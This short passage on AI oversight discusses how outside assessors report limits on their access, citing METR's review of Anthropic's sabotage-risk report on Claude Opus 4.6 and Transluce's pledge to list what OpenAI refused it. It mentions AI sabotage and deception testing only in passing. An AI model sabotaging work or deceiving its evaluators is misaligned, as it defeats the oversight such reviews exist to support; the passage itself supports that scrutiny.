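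Readers can judge assessors partly by how they report the limits on their work. In a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed whether the company's redactions were justified and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. Transluce, which is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, has promised to list the access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A legislator who can't judge a test of deception can still read that list and ask OpenAI to explain each refusal.
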